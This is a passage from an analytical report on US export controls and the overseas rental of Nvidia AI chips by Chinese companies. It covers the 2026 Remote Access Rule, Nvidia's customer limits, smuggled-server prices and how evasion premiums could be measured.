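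Epoch AI tracks overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants, and about 94 percent of the computing power at those sites is at three in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. DayOne runs two of them and Bridge runs the third. Most of the rest is at Oracle's site on Batam. Epoch's count may overstate how concentrated the rented chips are, because very large sites are easier to find than a few hundred chips in an ordinary building. But if the count is roughly right, BIS could learn about most of the rented capacity by getting good records from these three operators.

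### Legal at the time, disputed now

Government officials and analysts generally treated these rentals as legal. Tan wrote in May 2026 that they were "perfectly legal", even in data centers inside the United States. BIS's guidance that month on chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. As late as November, the Financial Times described leases like Tencent's as allowed under the rules at the time, according to a summary in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, *Американци отмениха сделка за 7 млрд. долара с китайска фирма*.

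Lawyers disagree about how much of this business falls under BIS's later claim about its 2023 rule. WilmerHale limits the claim to purchases and to majority use of a data center, while National Law Review takes it to mean that exporting chips to provide computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

The disagreement affects how the cases in the table are judged. On the narrower reading, Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan raise no problem if other customers used most of the data center, while INF Tech's rental is doubtful if it was the only user of Indosat's servers. On the broader reading, both may have been violations. Outsiders can rarely tell what share of a data center one customer used. ChinaTalk reports that 69 percent of DayOne's revenue comes from a company it believes is ByteDance, but that revenue comes from leasing buildings and power, so it does not show that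 customer's share of the computing.

Apart from the disputed cases, the rentals count as legal avoidance. They are not chip smuggling, because the chips stayed where the exporter sent them. The allegation that Moonshot illegally obtained hardware is separate from its alleged rental in Thailand.

### The 2026 review of remote access

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026 drew new attention to foreign chip rentals, because the model scored nearly as high as the latest American systems. Within days of the White House accusation, BIS's enforcement arm began reviewing how Chinese AI companies reach Nvidia chips overseas. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were listing countries with black markets that move chips into China and, in a separate list, countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely.

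The second list was unusual because enforcement officials were documenting something they did not then consider an offense. The list could help BIS decide where new rules were most needed, but BIS could learn little from a list of countries about which customer was using which chips. For that it would have needed data centers' own records, which it had no clear power to demand. The department's policy was also inconsistent. The department had shelved a draft rule to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and President Trump had allowed sales of H200s to China itself.

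### Nvidia's 50 percent limit

Nvidia acted before the government did, telling cloud companies in early November to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers, according to 24 Chasa's summary of a Financial Times report. NDTV Profit describes the policy as a refusal to supply buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. Neither outlet gives Nvidia's reason for choosing half, but the figure matches the one in BIS's reading of the 2023 rule.

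A percentage limit, unlike a fixed threshold, lets larger operators rent more chips to Chinese companies. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's limit, although that is more than six times what the Remote Access Rule now allows without a license. An operator with 1,000 H100s that rented 600 to a Chinese company would lose its supply from Nvidia, even though it stayed under the rule's threshold. The limit also gave operators a reason to add other customers instead of dropping Chinese ones. An operator that rented 3,000 of its 5,000 chips to a Chinese company could comply by buying another 1,500 and renting them to a European company.

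The limit was the main private restriction for only a few weeks before chip sellers began warning cloud companies not to serve any Chinese firms, as Mint's *Nvidia chip buyers told to rule out Chinese firms as customers* also reports.

### Contracts canceled or in doubt

Oracle canceled Tencent's lease about two weeks before the rule came out. Reuters' *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026) relays the Financial Times' account that US officials had raised concerns with Oracle. Senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had also visited Tencent and asked it to support Chinese chips. Oracle knew who its customer was and the lease was legal, so the largest cancellation on record resulted from political pressure by two governments rather than from a customer check.

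Deliveries have slowed sharply since the announcement on November 16. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers in those countries that the companies could not ship servers already on order. Sellers are looking for new buyers for thousands of Nvidia B300s meant for data centers with Chinese customers, according to Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*.

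Lenders have reacted quickly as well, because many of them had accepted contracts with Chinese customers as security. Data center companies in the Asia-Pacific region have borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, The Business Times reports from Bloomberg figures. Several deals are now in doubt:

- Bankers are reconsidering a plan to finance Nvidia chips that Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean company, would buy to serve ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.
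- PaleBlueDot AI, an American cloud company, borrowed $255 million for chips in Japan that the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu will use. One of its lenders is taking legal advice on whether the new rule could force early repayment.
- GMI Cloud wants to borrow $300 million for chips in Thailand to serve Tencent. A proposed term would make it repay everything early if Tencent joins a US restriction list.

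The GMI term predates the rule. Lenders had already begun to ask for large termination fees and higher upfront payments on loans for chips with Chinese users. Banks can therefore enforce export policy without checking anyone's identity, by refusing to bear the risk that serving a known customer will become illegal.

The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Delayed contracts may resume once BIS issues a license or the lawyers agree on what the rule means, so the total is better evidence of disruption than of lasting denial.

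Some existing rentals may continue. ChinaTalk points out that the exception for recommender systems could cover much of what a short-video company does in Johor. If BIS interprets the exception loosely, ByteDance could keep a large share of its chips there. BIS has not published criteria for approving licenses, so operators can't easily predict which customers they can keep after the February deadline.

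### Reactions of host governments

Malaysia has a lot to lose by offending either the United States or China. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of its approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). The United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, and China invested about 38 billion.

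Malaysia's government has supported enforcement against particular companies. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* quotes the trade ministry as saying the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". After the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List in late November, Malaysia arranged for data centers to be told not to host or serve them. The Straits Times' account of the list includes PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but "PT" is an Indonesian company designation, so the listing may also affect Megaspeed's business in Indonesia.

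Malaysia's instruction to data centers covers only seven named companies, not Chinese customers in general, so a Malaysian operator that rents 3,000 H100s to the Shenzhen company without a US license would not necessarily break Malaysian law. Enforcement against ordinary Chinese tenants still depends on BIS's control over chip supplies. Tan expected host countries to object to cloud controls because the controls would reduce their revenue and extend American authority over infrastructure in their territory.

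China's commerce ministry called the new rules an abuse of export controls, Hindustan Times reports, and Beijing has threatened countermeasures. But the visit to Tencent suggests that some Chinese officials also see a benefit in fewer foreign rentals, because they want Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

### Where the demand can go

The rule slows Chinese developers less if they replace more of the lost capacity. In ChinaTalk's model, every extra 10 percent of rented capacity that the rule stops puts China's frontier computing power slightly more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. By that estimate, Chinese companies would recover more than three months of the delay if they replaced a third of the rented capacity elsewhere.

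The United States is the most obvious alternative, since the rule does not cover data centers there. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may build their own data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. ChinaTalk expects BIS to deal with this gap. Even if it remains open, a large American provider may be unwilling to use it. Oracle gave up a $7 billion contract even though it was legal, and a similar contract in Virginia would attract at least as much attention from Washington.

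Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that Chinese AI companies are already exploring access to data centers in the United States and Europe through local companies with no obvious ties to China. Using a local company in Virginia hides the customer but does not break the Remote Access Rule. In Germany, however, the same arrangement would be evasion if the customer used more than the threshold amount without a license and hid its identity to avoid needing one.

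Japan and most of Europe are outside the rule's list of countries where nearly every shipment of advanced chips needs a license. The Business Times says that Japan is not subject to the new rule at all. But National Law Review describes the control on data centers as worldwide, and a Japanese data center that serves Tencent above the threshold falls under it. BIS does not review every shipment to Japan, so it relies more on sellers to ask about customers than it does for shipments to the listed countries.

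Holland & Knight reports that the rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates, unless the transaction involves only preapproved companies. A data center there would have to pass a government review before it had any of them to rent to a hidden customer.

Some demand could return to China. Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that the Commerce Department approved sales of more than 879,000 H200-class chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Together, these chips would provide nearly three quarters as much computing power as ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented total. It is unclear how many arrived, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping them. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own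 data centers in Southeast Asia, but that BIS returned the applications without a decision.

Smuggled chips are another possible replacement, but sources disagree about how many there are. Nanos and colleagues claim that enough restricted Nvidia chips to use more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. They rely partly on trade statistics in which China records far more servers arriving from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. Those statistics also include ordinary servers, though they argue that the high price per unit suggests AI chips. The insiders quoted by Hindustan Times say China has built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, but that these fall far short of its training needs. Stricter checks on rentals could increase the incentive to smuggle.

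### How fast capacity can move

Electricity use gives a rough estimate of how much data center capacity the displaced demand would need. Clifford Kurz, an analyst at S&P Global Ratings, puts the rule's threshold at about one megawatt of contracted power, according to Toyo Keizai's *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*. At that rate, 1.2 million H100s would need about 1.6 gigawatts, or less with newer chips that do more work per watt. ChinaTalk cites an expected 56 gigawatts of data center capacity in the United States by the end of 2026, so the whole Chinese rental market would use about 3 percent of it.

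Capacity that nobody has already reserved is hard to find. American cloud companies plan their sites around their own needs and those of large AI developers. Self-built data centers made up 48 percent of US live capacity in June 2026, according to Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. A newcomer has to rent from the owners of those centers or compete for the remaining capacity. Building a new site can take years because of the wait for permits, transformers and a grid connection.

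Long contracts also slow a company's move to another country, and customers outside Southeast Asia reserve large clusters well ahead too. Suppose the Shenzhen company has prepaid 30 percent of a five-year contract for 3,000 H100s in Johor, and the operator fails to get a license by February 2027. The company has to stop using the chips and may spend months in dispute over its prepayment. It can move its data to Germany within days, but a German operator with 3,000 suitable chips in one place has probably promised them to another customer.

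The chips in Johor can free up capacity elsewhere without being moved. Leon reports that Asian operators are now offering their servers to American customers. If an American company rents the 3,000 chips in Johor instead of renting in Germany, the German operator has 3,000 chips free. The Shenzhen company could then try to rent them through a front. This exchange needs no new buildings or power lines, so it could happen much faster than construction. The German operator's checks limit it, as does American companies' willingness to use sites in Johor, which may be too far from their users or engineers.

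In 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on countries such as Malaysia might not greatly reduce total chip shipments, because demand would shift to allied countries and American cloud companies. The Remote Access Rule could still succeed without changing total shipments, if different companies end up using the chips.

Smaller customers can move more easily, since a company that needs 200 H100s can find them in many countries and would be well under the threshold in any of them. Its main obstacle is that chip sellers have told cloud companies to avoid Chinese customers altogether. A developer that wants 50,000 chips in one place would face a shortage of sites even with a perfect false identity.

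### Will hosts switch to Chinese chips?

Critics of strict controls argue that the cost of checking customers and turning some away will drive foreign data centers toward Chinese chips. Tan notes that the market for leasing data center space in Southeast Asia may grow 42 percent faster than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years. If data centers there chose Chinese chips, the region's countries might also adopt Chinese technical standards, and the United States would lose the leverage that makes its rules effective abroad. Nvidia has made the same argument, warning that America "cannot afford to lose all of Asia next", The Next Web reports.

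The cost of the checks alone is unlikely to make hosts switch to Chinese chips. Suppose, for illustration, that checks add 1 percent to a host's costs, while Chinese chips give it 30 percent less computing power for the same money. The host would lose far more by switching than by complying. It has a much stronger reason to switch if it would otherwise lose its main customer. If a Johor data center earns most of its revenue from one Chinese company and its Nvidia orders are on hold, its operator might well consider installing Huawei chips to keep that tenant.

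A data center in Johor would have trouble getting Huawei's Ascend chips, because few are available for export, and the Remote Access Rule may make the shortage worse for now. Chinese developers that lose their foreign rentals need more chips at home, where officials are pressing them to buy Chinese ones, so they would compete with Johor for the same supply. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model on Ascend chips, according to people who spoke to Hindustan Times. The rule also tightened controls on factories that make chips for Chinese designers. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, says that the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu.

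It is also unclear whether looser rules would keep customers buying American hardware. The Institute for Security and Technology finds that allowing H200 sales to China does not appear to have changed China's drive to build its own chips. This is only partial evidence about Malaysia or Indonesia, because they have no domestic equivalent of Huawei to promote and may care more about price and supply.

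The shortage may ease, since Huawei plans to release two new AI chips in 2027 and more in 2028 and 2029, although by the companies' own specifications these will still trail Nvidia's best. Many hosts will choose their next generation of hardware in those years.

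## What rental prices of restricted chips show about the controls

A covered customer that hides its identity to rent Nvidia chips usually has to pay a front company, a reseller or a willing host for help. The price it pays is therefore evidence of how hard the checks are to get past.

Suppose ordinary customers in Malaysia pay $7 per chip-hour, and an intermediary spends another $1 per chip-hour to disguise the Shenzhen company, counting the risk of a penalty. If the intermediary charges $10, a competitor can offer the same chips for $9 and still make money. With enough competitors, the price should fall to about $8. The evasion premium is then:

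evasion premium = (restricted price − ordinary price) / ordinary price = (8 − 7) / 7 = 14 percent

If only two or three intermediaries can get chips, they can charge as much as the customer's next-best option costs. A high premium may then reflect their profits more than the difficulty of evasion.

The rental price also leaves out some of the customer's costs of evasion. In the earlier example of a $50 million rental, evasion cost a third as much as the ordinary bill, but the markup was only 20 percent. The rest was the cost of the cover and the expected loss from detection.

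### Three different prices

A Chinese company can buy a smuggled server, rent chips that are already in China, or rent chips abroad. Only the price of renting abroad is direct evidence about KYC checks, though news reports often treat all three prices as measures of how well the controls work.

The price of a smuggled server depends mainly on the traders who smuggle it and the customs officers and prosecutors who pursue them. Rents inside China depend on all the chips in the country, including A100s that Nvidia sold there legally until 2022. Chinese hosts have no reason to turn away Chinese customers. Only customers who rent abroad deal with compute providers that are expected under US rules to check them.

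### Smuggled servers in China

Most of the recent reports are about a server with eight B300s, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026) gives Reuters' figures, and Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* gives those of the Financial Times. The table's figures for November come from Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) and from a Washington Post report cited in The Insider's *В Китае открыто продают запрещенные к экспорту в Китай чипы Nvidia*. The latest figure is from the South China Morning Post, as cited in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026).

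| Date | Price in China | Price elsewhere | Premium | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 14% | The Standard |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 82% | The Standard |
| Mid-2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 | 175% | Thubron |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | $600,000 | 367% | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 400–580% | The Insider |
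| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 150–290% | Freedom Bunker |

The last two rows show similar prices in China but very different premiums, because the reports give different US prices for the server. The price in China is therefore a better guide to the trend than the premium is.

That price had almost reached its peak before BIS announced the Remote Access Rule on November 16, so the rule accounts for little of the rise. Reuters' sources attributed the earlier increase partly to a crackdown on smuggling, including the March prosecution of a Supermicro co-founder. Demand was also growing quickly. The Standard cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's token use rose from 5 percent to 32 percent in the year to March 2026.

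Some of the offers may be fake. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports that people familiar with the trade warned of middlemen and scammers. A buyer who receives a server gets no service or support from Nvidia, so running it will cost more than even an accurate price suggests.

### Renting chips inside China

In 2024 the Financial Times found that restricted chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Four small Chinese providers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* gives a US price of about $10 for the same setup, so the Chinese price was about 40 percent lower.

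On September 21, 2026, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* reported an offer in eastern China of 87,000 yuan a month for a server with eight H100s, on a one-year contract. At about 730 hours a month and 6.8 yuan to the dollar, that is $2.19 per chip-hour. *Compute is revenue*, a note from the Singaporean bank UOB, gives an ordinary rate of $2.65, so the Chinese offer was 17 percent below the ordinary rate.

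The next table repeats the calculation for other chips, using Reuters' April report and two price reports from Shanghai Metals Market, *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* and *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000*. The ordinary prices for the B300 and H200 come from an index that the investor Tunguz cited in April 2026, though the B300 row uses the index's price for the slightly older B200.

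| Date and chip | Rent in China for eight chips | Per chip-hour | Ordinary price | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, A100 | $6 an hour | $0.75 | $1.25 | −40% |
| April 2026, B300 | Up to 190,000 yuan a month | $4.78 | $4.95 | −3% |
| September 2026, H200 | 134,000 yuan a month | $3.37 | $3.15 | 7% |
| September 2026, H100 | 87,000 yuan a month | $2.19 | $2.65 | −17% |
| October 2026, A100 | 39,000 yuan a month | $0.98 | $1.62 | −39% |

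These premiums are rough estimates, because the contracts differ in length and the H200 prices are five months apart. But they are far below the premiums on smuggled servers. In April a B300 server cost 82 percent more to buy in China than in the United States, while B300 chips rented for about the usual price. Owners who had bought servers before the price rose could still profit at that rent.

Low rents inside China do not show that customer checks abroad failed, since no foreign provider was involved. The Financial Times took the low rents as a sign of widespread smuggling and a busy resale market, but A100 rents are weak evidence even of smuggling, because a provider could have bought its A100s lawfully before the ban.

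The newest chips are now much harder to find. A Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had long been out of stock for both purchase and rent. Freedom Bunker reported that another reseller said B300 rents in China had risen nearly 10 percent since mid-November, but it did not give the actual rent.

### Renting abroad as a Chinese customer

The only public figure for how much extra Chinese customers pay to rent chips abroad seems to come from Moonshot's attempt to rent Blackwell chips in Europe. According to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026), one of CNBC's sources described a proposal for Moonshot to pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. Some of the talks were about clusters of at least 8,000 chips. No source said that Moonshot had completed a deal.

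How much a larger upfront payment raises the effective hourly price depends on whether the host credits the extra money toward later bills. Suppose an ordinary customer pays $20 million upfront on a $100 million contract, and the Chinese customer pays 40 percent more upfront, or $28 million. If the host deducts the extra $8 million from later bills, the customer loses only the interest, perhaps $800,000 for a year at 10 percent, which is a premium of less than 1 percent. The premium rises to 8 percent if the host keeps the $8 million as a fee.

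CNBC attributed the premium to hosts and their lenders wanting protection against a future ban. Doubts about how far BIS's 2023 rule reached may also have contributed. The premium was not a charge for evasion, since such rentals generally counted as legal avoidance at the time.

The ordinary price abroad is better documented. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports an index from the start-up Liquid Compute, which tracks more than 200 data center companies. A B300 rented for $4.55 per chip-hour in November 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 on November 24. Liquid Compute's chief executive attributes the recent fall to Asian hosts that had counted on Chinese customers and now have spare chips. But he also says prices had already fallen during October, so the rule can't explain the whole decline.

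The gap between rents abroad and the $3 million price of a smuggled server might seem to show that Chinese customers can no longer rent abroad. The same money would rent eight B300s for about six years at $7.19 per chip-hour, or for more than four and a half years at a 30 percent premium. A company that could easily rent through a front company would have little reason to buy the server.

However, traders were already asking $2.8 million in early November, when Chinese companies could still rent abroad legally. Some buyers presumably wanted to keep their data at home or avoid depending on a foreign host, and others may not have found a host with enough chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* notes that a customer renting abroad may have to share capacity and wait for another company to install the chips. Buyers with these concerns might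 pay a lot for a smuggled server even if KYC checks had no effect.

### Other influences on the price

Idle chips can make a restricted chip cheap to rent even under strict controls. The 2024 discount coincided with a fall in demand for rented chips in China. KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic* (2024) reports that over ten months, H100 rents fell from at least 120,000 yuan a month to about 75,000. It gives these prices per chip, but they look more like prices for an eight-chip server. The idle chips in Asia could now similarly lower the price that hidden customers pay.

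Subsidies can also hold prices down. In September 2026 a university in northwestern China charged 1.2 yuan an hour for a consumer Nvidia chip that a commercial provider rented out for 1.92 yuan. Shanghai Metals Market advises against comparing the two directly. If a Chinese city pays for a host's building or electricity, the host's prices may stay low even when chips are scarce.

Licensed sales affect the price of every chip that can do similar work. Buyers in China sometimes accept H200s in place of H100s, so a large licensed shipment of H200s would lower H100 rents too. Kasanmascheff reports in *Nvidia B300 Chip Exporters Have to Find New Buyers* that Nvidia made only limited shipments and had stopped them by November 20. This may have raised rents in the same weeks that the new rule took effect.

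Chinese chips also limit what customers will pay for Nvidia chips. In September, Shanghai Metals Market recorded monthly rents of 66,000 yuan for a Huawei 910C server and 69,000 yuan for a server with Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. As Huawei's chips improve, rents for Nvidia chips may fall even if evasion becomes no easier.

Two servers with the same chips may also differ in value. A scattered group of machines should cost less than a cluster with the fast connections that large training runs need. One data center in southern China charged 11,500 yuan a month for a server with eight consumer chips and another 1,000 yuan for fast networking, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month*. Networking alone would therefore make one server 9 percent more expensive than another with the same chips.

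The risk of losing the chips affects purchases and rentals differently. A trader can lose a smuggled server at the border and will charge for that risk. Once the server is in China, the risk is much smaller, because Chinese law does not ban its sale. The Standard reports that many Chinese technology companies still avoid owning such hardware for fear of US sanctions, and they may pay more to rent it. A customer renting abroad instead risks losing its access and prepaid fees.

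### Why the quotations are unreliable

The Chinese rental market has no standard terms, and Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026) describes its actual transaction prices as opaque. Shanghai Metals Market's *Indices trade flat across the board* found one Huawei chip renting online for 42 percent more than telecommunications carriers charged for it directly, a larger gap than many plausible evasion premiums.

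Many quotations cover only a few servers. The offer of 87,000 yuan a month was for four servers, with nine more awaiting confirmation. A customer that wants 3,000 H100s needs 375 servers and may pay a different price. In northwestern China, 256 H200 servers cost slightly more each on a five-year contract than 32 did in another region, and earlier customers there had trouble with delivery.

Taxes can distort the comparison too. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026) describes a Chinese index that includes value-added tax, whereas American price quotes usually leave out sales tax.

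Servers can be so scarce that customers can't rent one at any price, which leaves no transaction for a price index to record. In September a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month for an H100 server, 18 percent above the top of the usual range, and found none. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a similar shortage outside China in early 2026, when prices were high and almost nothing was available.

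Combining many price quotations helps. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of prices from clouds and marketplaces, together with surveys of contract prices. But adding more sources like these won't show the evasion premium if none of them includes hidden customers.

### Why price needs quantity

A low evasion premium could mean that intermediaries can disguise customers cheaply, in which case restricted customers would keep renting a lot of computing power. It could also mean that few restricted customers want the chips, perhaps because they have switched to Huawei chips or their projects no longer need the power, in which case they would rent little.

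Suppose covered customers rented 100,000 chips abroad before the rule, at a 3 percent premium, and a year later they rent 10,000 at a 10 percent premium. Their rentals have fallen by 90 percent, even though the premium is still low enough to suggest that evasion is cheap. The remaining customers may be those whose identities are best hidden, who pay their intermediaries little because the risk is low.

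If they instead rented 100,000 chips as before but paid a 60 percent premium, the rule would have made computing power much more expensive without denying it to them. That might satisfy a government that wanted to raise their costs, but it would not satisfy one that wanted to keep them from getting computing power.

A high price can also reduce the number of chips people buy. A Shenzhen trader told the Washington Post that prices rise when the United States or Nvidia restricts supply, but that demand becomes very low past a certain point. Prices then stop rising because buyers have given up, even though the chips are no easier to get.

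The amount of computing power rented is harder to measure than its price, but estimates from before the rule give a baseline. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected remote access to supply about 24 percent of China's computing power by the end of the year and 31 percent by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. A much lower share at the end of 2027 would suggest that the rule had reduced rentals, unless China's total computing power had grown unexpectedly fast.

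### A test of the November 2026 rule

The Remote Access Rule makes it possible to compare prices for covered customers and others before and after a fixed date. Both groups should be renting the same chip in the same country, so that a change in electricity costs or local demand affects both. The change in the premium is:

change = (C₁ − O₁) / O₁ − (C₀ − O₀) / O₀

C is the price for covered customers and O is the price for others. The small 0 marks prices before the rule, and the 1 marks prices after it.

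As an illustration, suppose that before the rule, covered customers in Malaysia paid $7.90 per chip-hour for B300s and others paid $7.70. After the rule, covered customers pay $9.00 and others pay $7.20. The premium for covered customers has risen from about 3 percent to 25 percent, or by 22 percentage points.

The premium rose partly because the price for other customers fell. If they still paid $7.70, the new premium would be only 17 percent. The rule itself may have lowered their price by leaving Asian hosts with idle chips. An analyst therefore needs to report both prices along with the premium, and compare them with prices in a market the rule affects less, such as the United States.

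Prices from September and October make a better baseline than prices from the days just before the rule took effect, because Nvidia's 50 percent limit was already in place by then. Some existing rentals may continue legally until the licensing deadline on February 17, 2027, so prices for large unlicensed rentals in third countries will consistently reflect evasion only after that date.

Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of "SMM Southeast Asia Compute Rental Retail Price"* (2026) announced a daily price series for Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, starting on September 1. The series covers chips such as the H100 and H200 and separates short rentals from one-year and three-year contracts. It includes only public retail prices, not privately negotiated deals, and does not separate covered customers from others.

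A company that wants 200 H100s is well below the rule's threshold. If it faces a new premium, the likely cause is chip sellers' refusal to supply hosts that have any Chinese customers. Comparing its premium with that of a company that wants 3,000 H100s would help separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the sellers' policy, although large orders may also be priced differently for ordinary commercial reasons.

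Nvidia's halt to server shipments to Southeast Asia will eventually raise prices for everyone there if demand recovers. According to WilmerHale, the rule gave shipments already on their way 30 days to finish under the old rules, so some servers may still arrive in the meantime. The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) reports that independent Malaysian operators face an indefinite wait, while subsidiaries of US companies can qualify for an exemption. The effect will therefore vary between hosts, and prices at the two kinds of operator should be compared separately.

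The hardest part of the test is finding the customers who evade the rule. A host that knows it is dealing with a covered customer will usually need a license for a large rental, so its price reflects the cost of complying. A customer that uses a front company looks like an ordinary customer in the host's records. Suppose the front pays the Malaysian data center $7.20 per chip-hour and charges the Shenzhen company $9.00. A price index based on the data center's records would show $7.20, and the 25 percent evasion premium would appear only in the front's contract with the Shenzhen company.

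Researchers would therefore have to collect prices from the customer's side, for example from resellers' offers to Chinese companies or from invoices that investigators obtain. They should also record how many chips each seller can deliver and how many requests fail. If sellers stop offering restricted chips, researchers will have no price from which to calculate a premium.

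## How far the checks constrain states, firms and non-state actors

How far the checks constrain an actor depends on how much computing power it needs, what alternatives it has, what evasion would cost it, and whether it fears exposure. An intelligence service could easily afford an evasion premium of 25 percent, but the same premium could put a start-up out of business. A small group that needs one server for an afternoon would probably never have to pay it, because few providers look closely at so small a rental.

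| Actor | Computing power needed | Alternatives to hidden renting | Cost of evasion | Fear of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state bodies | A few servers for most tasks, over 100,000 chips for a frontier model | Chinese chips, state-owned clusters, smuggled chips | Affordable, mostly the cover and the markup | Low |
| Smaller embargoed states | Usually less than 758 H100s | Small legal rentals, open-weight models | High for their budgets | Low if they are already under sanctions |
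| Large Chinese AI firms | Tens of thousands of chips or more for flagship models | Chinese chips, licensed chips, more efficient methods | A moderate premium, but large rentals are hard to hide | High |
| Non-state groups | One or two servers | Their own hardware, stolen accounts | Close to zero | Varies, and highest for people within reach of the police |

### What the Chinese state can use instead

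ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted China's AI chips by source in April 2026. It measured them in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak eight-bit speed with an H100's.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
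| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Only the chips rented abroad involve a foreign compute provider that could check its customer. Without those chips, China would still have had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

The state's own work probably needs a small part of that supply. A companion ChinaTalk article estimates demand, and puts government surveillance, military-related AI and industrial systems together at about 45,000 H100-equivalents running at any moment. At the article's assumed 55 percent utilization, this takes about 82,000 installed chips, or 9 percent of the Chinese-made total. The author has less confidence in this figure than in any other, since military use leaves almost no public trace. But even if the true figure were five times higher, it would take less than half of the Chinese-made chips.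 Some military uses could not rely on a foreign cloud anyway because, as Tan notes, autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions require physical access to the chips.

Training a frontier model is harder with domestic hardware. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. ChinaTalk counts the same chip as 77 percent of an H100, so using the lower figure would reduce the domestic total by about 109,000 H100-equivalents.

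China also has few very large clusters. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the United States. Cottier and Bye expect the site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

A Chinese state body that still wanted foreign chips could afford a cover and maintain it for years, as North Korea has done with its remote workers. An intelligence service could plausibly rent 3,000 H100s through a front company, but renting 100,000 chips this way would require fooling or colluding with several of the world's largest hosts.

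The checks probably constrain the state more indirectly than directly. If it relies on models that Alibaba or Moonshot train on rented chips, a check that slows those firms also slows the state.

### How many chips smugglers bring in

The size of the smuggling trade limits what the checks can achieve against anyone able to buy from it. Three estimates use related methods.

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
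|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

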